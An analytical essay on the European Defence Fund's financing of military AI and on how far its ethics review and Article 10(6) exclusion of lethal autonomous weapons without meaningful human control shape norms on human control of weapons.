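The European Parliament has called for an international ban on autonomous weapons in at least three non-binding resolutions. In September 2018 it called for a ban on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapon systems that can strike without meaningful human control. It restated this position in January 2021, in a resolution that also covered military AI more widely, and in February 2022 it insisted that states start negotiating a binding treaty. Meanwhile, the EU pays companies to develop military AI through the European Defence Fund, which it set up in 2021 to support joint defence research and development.

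The European Defence Fund has €9.453 billion for 2021 to 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), as amended, with a third for research and the rest for development. Fiott (2026) gives a lower total of €7.3 billion and counts 282 projects worth about €5.2 billion in the first five rounds.

In the 2021 round, the European Commission selected 60 of 142 proposals and awarded them about €1.17 billion, according to *The European Defence Fund* (2025) by ENAAT, a network of groups that oppose the arms trade. For the 2025 round it received 410 proposals, according to its *Record response to European Defence Fund 2025 call* (2025), and in April 2026 it chose 57. The success rate fell from 42 to 14 percent, which gives applicants more reason to write what they think the Commission wants to read. The total for the latest awards is usually given as €1.07 billion, but the amounts in Defense News'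 *EU pumps over 1 billion into defense R&D centered around Ukraine war* (2026), €675 million for development and €332 million for research, add up to €1.007 billion.

It is hard to say how much of this money goes to AI, because the Fund has no fixed budget for it. In a statement that IEU Monitoring republished, the Commission calls AI a "technological enabler", so it can be part of a tank project as easily as a software project.

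According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Parliament supports AI in defence but wants a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons, and it passed the Fund's regulation together with the member states. A member can consistently support software that sorts drone footage while opposing a weapon that selects its own human targets. These positions conflict only if the Fund's projects move armed forces towards the weapons that Parliament wants to ban.

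Bode and Huelss do not mention the Fund in their abstract, where they locate the back door in how companies design AI. Their reference list includes the Fund's regulation and a 2022 Commission press release about investing almost €1.2 billion in defence. In a note, they explain that they study military AI rather than the whole of an emerging European military-industrial complex. Treating the Fund's grants as a back door therefore extends their idea to another case, which needs its own evidence.

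### From a call topic to a prototype

A grant can shape a norm if it pays for a design that armed forces later buy and get used to. A possible example is FaRADAI, an €18 million project on adaptive AI mentioned by Tech Policy Press. The companies taking part include Hensoldt, a German sensor maker that Fiott finds in 24 of the Fund's projects between 2021 and 2025.

Governments help choose what the European Defence Fund will support before companies bid. Each year the Commission adopts a work programme listing the topics on which companies may bid. It drafts the programme with representatives of the member states, the European Defence Agency and the EEAS, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail*, and cannot adopt it if the member states' committee gives no opinion. Parliament has no vote. A project like FaRADAI needs a topic that fits it, and the choice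 of topics can favour a certain use of machines. For example, one topic for 2026 is a semi-autonomous vessel, so officials have decided that the ship should do some things by itself before any company has designed it. However much this choice shapes norms, it is a formal decision by public bodies, so it doesn't count as regulation through the back door.

The companies have more influence over the bid. Normally, at least three organisations from three countries have to apply together. One of them coordinates the project, and Fiott writes that the coordinator usually devised the original concept. The same large firms take part year after year. In his count, Thales appears 105 times and Leonardo 75 times.

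Evaluators score bids on excellence, innovation, competitiveness, European autonomy, cross-border cooperation and the quality of the work plan. None of these six criteria concerns human control. A team that designs a clearer display for the operator gets no points for it unless the evaluators consider it innovative or good work. The criteria fit the Fund's general objective, which is a more competitive and innovative defence industry. Lingevicius observes in *Tracing Military AI in the EU* that the EU still presents such programmes mainly as industrial policy, although it left the military out of the AI Act.

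An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to new data. Its designers must decide, for example, whether it can change during a mission or only after someone has tested the change, and whether the operator will know about it. These decisions can matter as much for human control as the firing modes of a missile battery. If the Fund opens a back door to regulation, it probably does so here, because a consortium can settle such details without a formal decision by anyone in public office.

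The consortium settles them under some scrutiny, because it has to submit an ethics self-assessment. Turek (2024), a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, describes what it must contain in *The European Defence Fund*. Applicants whose project involves AI have to state which functions of a weapon system will be automated or autonomous, and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, they must also explain how people will "maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process.

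The Commission then screens the proposal with help from outside experts and orders a fuller assessment if it sees serious ethical problems. It must reject a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable. If it approves a sensitive one, it writes conditions into the grant agreement. A consortium like FaRADAI's might, for example, have to record every change the system makes to itself. These conditions let the Commission turn a vague principle into a specific duty that a company must accept to get the money.

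The Fund pays up to the full cost of research but normally only 20 percent of the cost of a prototype, or 55 percent with every available bonus. The consortium must find the rest and show that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology. Those countries must also agree on the technical specifications, which gives governments another chance to demand a longer decision time or a manual mode. The design is also harder to abandon once two ministries have endorsed it.

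The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) now lets the Commission shorten and simplify decisions on "disruptive" technologies, meaning those that could radically change how armed forces operate. Projects on these technologies also don't need three partners. They still go through ethics review, but the Commission will probably spend less time on them, even though they are the projects most likely to upset existing norms.

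No one can yet say whether any of this has changed a norm. According to a separate briefing on the Fund by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), no project had finished when the Commission carried out its interim evaluation, published in June 2025. The Fund has produced hardly any practice to study, compared with the decades of air defence practice available to Bode and Watts.

### What the Fund may not pay for

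The best evidence against the idea of a back door is Article 10(6) of the regulation, where legislators openly set a limit before companies could settle the matter by design. The article excludes from funding products and technologies that international law prohibits, as well as lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans without the possibility of meaningful human control over which targets they select and engage.

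Parliament inserted this rule. The Commission had mentioned such weapons only in the preamble of its proposal, and had let their eligibility depend on future developments in international law. According to Greens/EFA's *Deal on EU fund a worrying gift to defence industry* (2019), the Green group secured the exclusion in negotiations with the member states that ended in February 2019, five months after Parliament's first resolution. The claim in the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) that Parliament's calls have never become legislation is not quite right, because although the EU has not banned the weapons, it has refused to fund some of them.

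Turek quotes three versions of the rule, and the differences are large.

| Version | Which weapons it covers | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal (preamble only) | Those designed for lethal strikes | "any human control" over engagement |
| Parliament's first amendment | Those that select and attack "individual targets" | "meaningful human control" |
| Final Article 10(6) | Those that strike "humans", with exceptions for early warning and defensive countermeasures | "the possibility for meaningful human control" |

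Parliament improved the standard by raising it from any control to meaningful control. The Commission's wording would not have covered a weapon if someone merely pressed a button without knowing what it was about to hit.

The final text is weaker than the first amendment in other ways. It requires only the "possibility" of human control, so a weapon with manual and automatic modes might qualify for money even if its crews come to rely on the automatic one, as Patriot's did. The text is also limited to strikes against humans, which leaves out weapons that attack radars or unmanned vehicles. It is less clear whether it covers a missile that is aimed at a tank and kills the crew.

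The exception for early warning systems changes little, because a system that only detects a threat doesn't strike anyone. The exception for defensive countermeasures matters more, but only for defences that may kill people, such as Patriot, which fires at crewed aircraft. A gun that shoots down rockets falls outside the rule anyway.

This comes close to the effect that Bode and Watts describe, in which weapons already in service influence new rules. European armies have long operated automated air defences, and EU legislators made an exception for defensive systems when they wrote their first rule on autonomy. But Turek does not say who asked for the exception or why. The legislators may instead have judged defensive weapons less dangerous, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did with Iron Dome. An amendment or a negotiator's note citing existing systems as the reason would settle the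 question.

The rule also covers only the EU's own money, so a member state can still develop an excluded weapon at its own expense. The rule applies to the development of weapons, but much of the work on military AI produces components. Software that recognises people in drone footage, for example, is not a weapon, and nothing in the wording plainly prevents a company from later building it into one with national funding.

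### Turek's case for using the rule as a model

Turek calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 member states voted for it in the Council. Some had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international debates, but she argues that they have now accepted it as a workable legal test. She also notes that the law forbids funding for some weapons and attaches conditions to the rest. This structure resembles the "two-tier" treaty that many participants in the UN talks favour, which would ban certain autonomous weapons and impose duties for the others.

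The vote is weaker evidence than she suggests. Governments voted on a whole regulation that gave their defence industries billions of euros, so a government that disliked one clause had good reason to accept it anyway. The clause was also easy to accept because it restricts only applicants for grants, whereas a treaty would restrict the governments' own armies. The governments have still not agreed with other states on a binding rule, which supports the sceptical reading.

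Turek infers from the separate clause on autonomous weapons that EU legislators thought existing international law was insufficient. That is plausible, but they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

A harder problem is that the regulation doesn't define its test of meaningful human control. One of its 24 definitions is of "control", but it refers to decisive influence over a company. The Commission therefore has to work out what the test requires of a weapon, one proposal at a time. Turek recognizes this difficulty, and her main recommendation is that officials who run the Fund should attend international talks and explain how they apply the test in practice. Otherwise, treaty negotiators can adopt the phrase but can't learn from the Fund's experience of applying it.

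She doesn't present the rule as sufficient either. She thinks autonomous weapons that target people pose dangers even when someone can control them, and that the EU's wording "should not be seen as an end point".

### Who can check the Commission's decisions

Outsiders know little about how the Commission applies the rule. It recruits the experts who help with the ethics review through ministries of defence, research institutes, universities, business associations and defence companies. The regulation requires the Commission to prevent conflicts of interest but also to keep the list of experts secret. According to European Business Review, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures the experts' independence. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since companies could lobby experts whose names they knew, and foreign intelligence services could approach them.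 But it also prevents outsiders from noticing if an expert has worked for an applicant.

*Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects*, a report by ENAAT and the peace research centre Centre Delàs, describes the self-assessment as box-ticking and finds that the Commission has excluded no company. The researchers looked closely at six projects from the 2021 round, which they consider a representative sample.

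The absence of exclusions may mean that the review is too lenient, as ENAAT believes. It may also mean that companies have read Article 10(6) and avoided proposing weapons it forbids, in which case the rule works without being enforced. A researcher would need the self-assessments, the experts' comments and the conditions in the grant agreements to tell which explanation is right.

AsktheEU's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund* (2024) records one request for such documents. The Commission extended its deadline to answer by 15 working days, to 9 July 2024, and the requester later appealed. Even Fiott, who supports the Fund and wants it to grow, writes that the public data do not show how successful any project has been.

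The regulation obliges the Commission to make the ethics procedures "as transparent as possible". Some of the material is surely classified for good reason, but the Commission could publish how many proposals it sent for a full ethics assessment, and a few anonymised examples of the conditions imposed, without compromising security. That would help show whether a proposal can fail for lack of meaningful human control.

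### Who ended up with the power

Two other articles in the special issue, both on European arms policy, present companies as less powerful than Bode and Huelss do. As Kruck and Weiss summarise Hoeffler's article, the Commission wanted the Fund to give the EU military capacities of its own. The member states had more bargaining power and refused, so the Commission had to settle for making rules. The regulation supports this account, since the EU doesn't own the products of development projects and has no claim to the intellectual property.

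Hoeffler's finding partly supports the idea of a back door. The Commission cannot build anything itself, so it depends on companies to propose designs and can influence them only through the conditions it attaches to its money. But on her account the Commission lost to governments, which approve the topics, agree on the specifications and decide what to buy. If operators have too little time to think, the ministries that accepted the specifications are at least as responsible as the companies that wrote the software.

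According to Kruck and Weiss's summary, Schilde treats defence firms as the rule-takers and shows how the EU uses regulation to create incentives for arms production. The Fund works in a similar way. To qualify for money, a firm has to find partners in other countries, keep the relevant facilities in Europe and, if owners from outside Europe control it, obtain guarantees from a government. The Commission can be strict about these conditions because there are seven applicants for every grant.

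Schilde's argument and that of Bode and Huelss can both be right, because they concern different rules. Firms follow the EU's rules on where they work and with whom, but they may still decide how much an operator sees on the screen. The ethics review is the only part of the Fund's procedure where the Commission could regularly intervene in such decisions, and it is also the part the public can check least.

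The Commission's defeat over ownership limits what even a strict review can achieve. Under the ethics guidelines, applicants should plan for risks after deployment as well as during development. But once a project ends, the companies own the results, and each member state decides on exports. A consortium could build a drone that requires a person's approval before every strike, and an army could later pay the same companies to remove that requirement.
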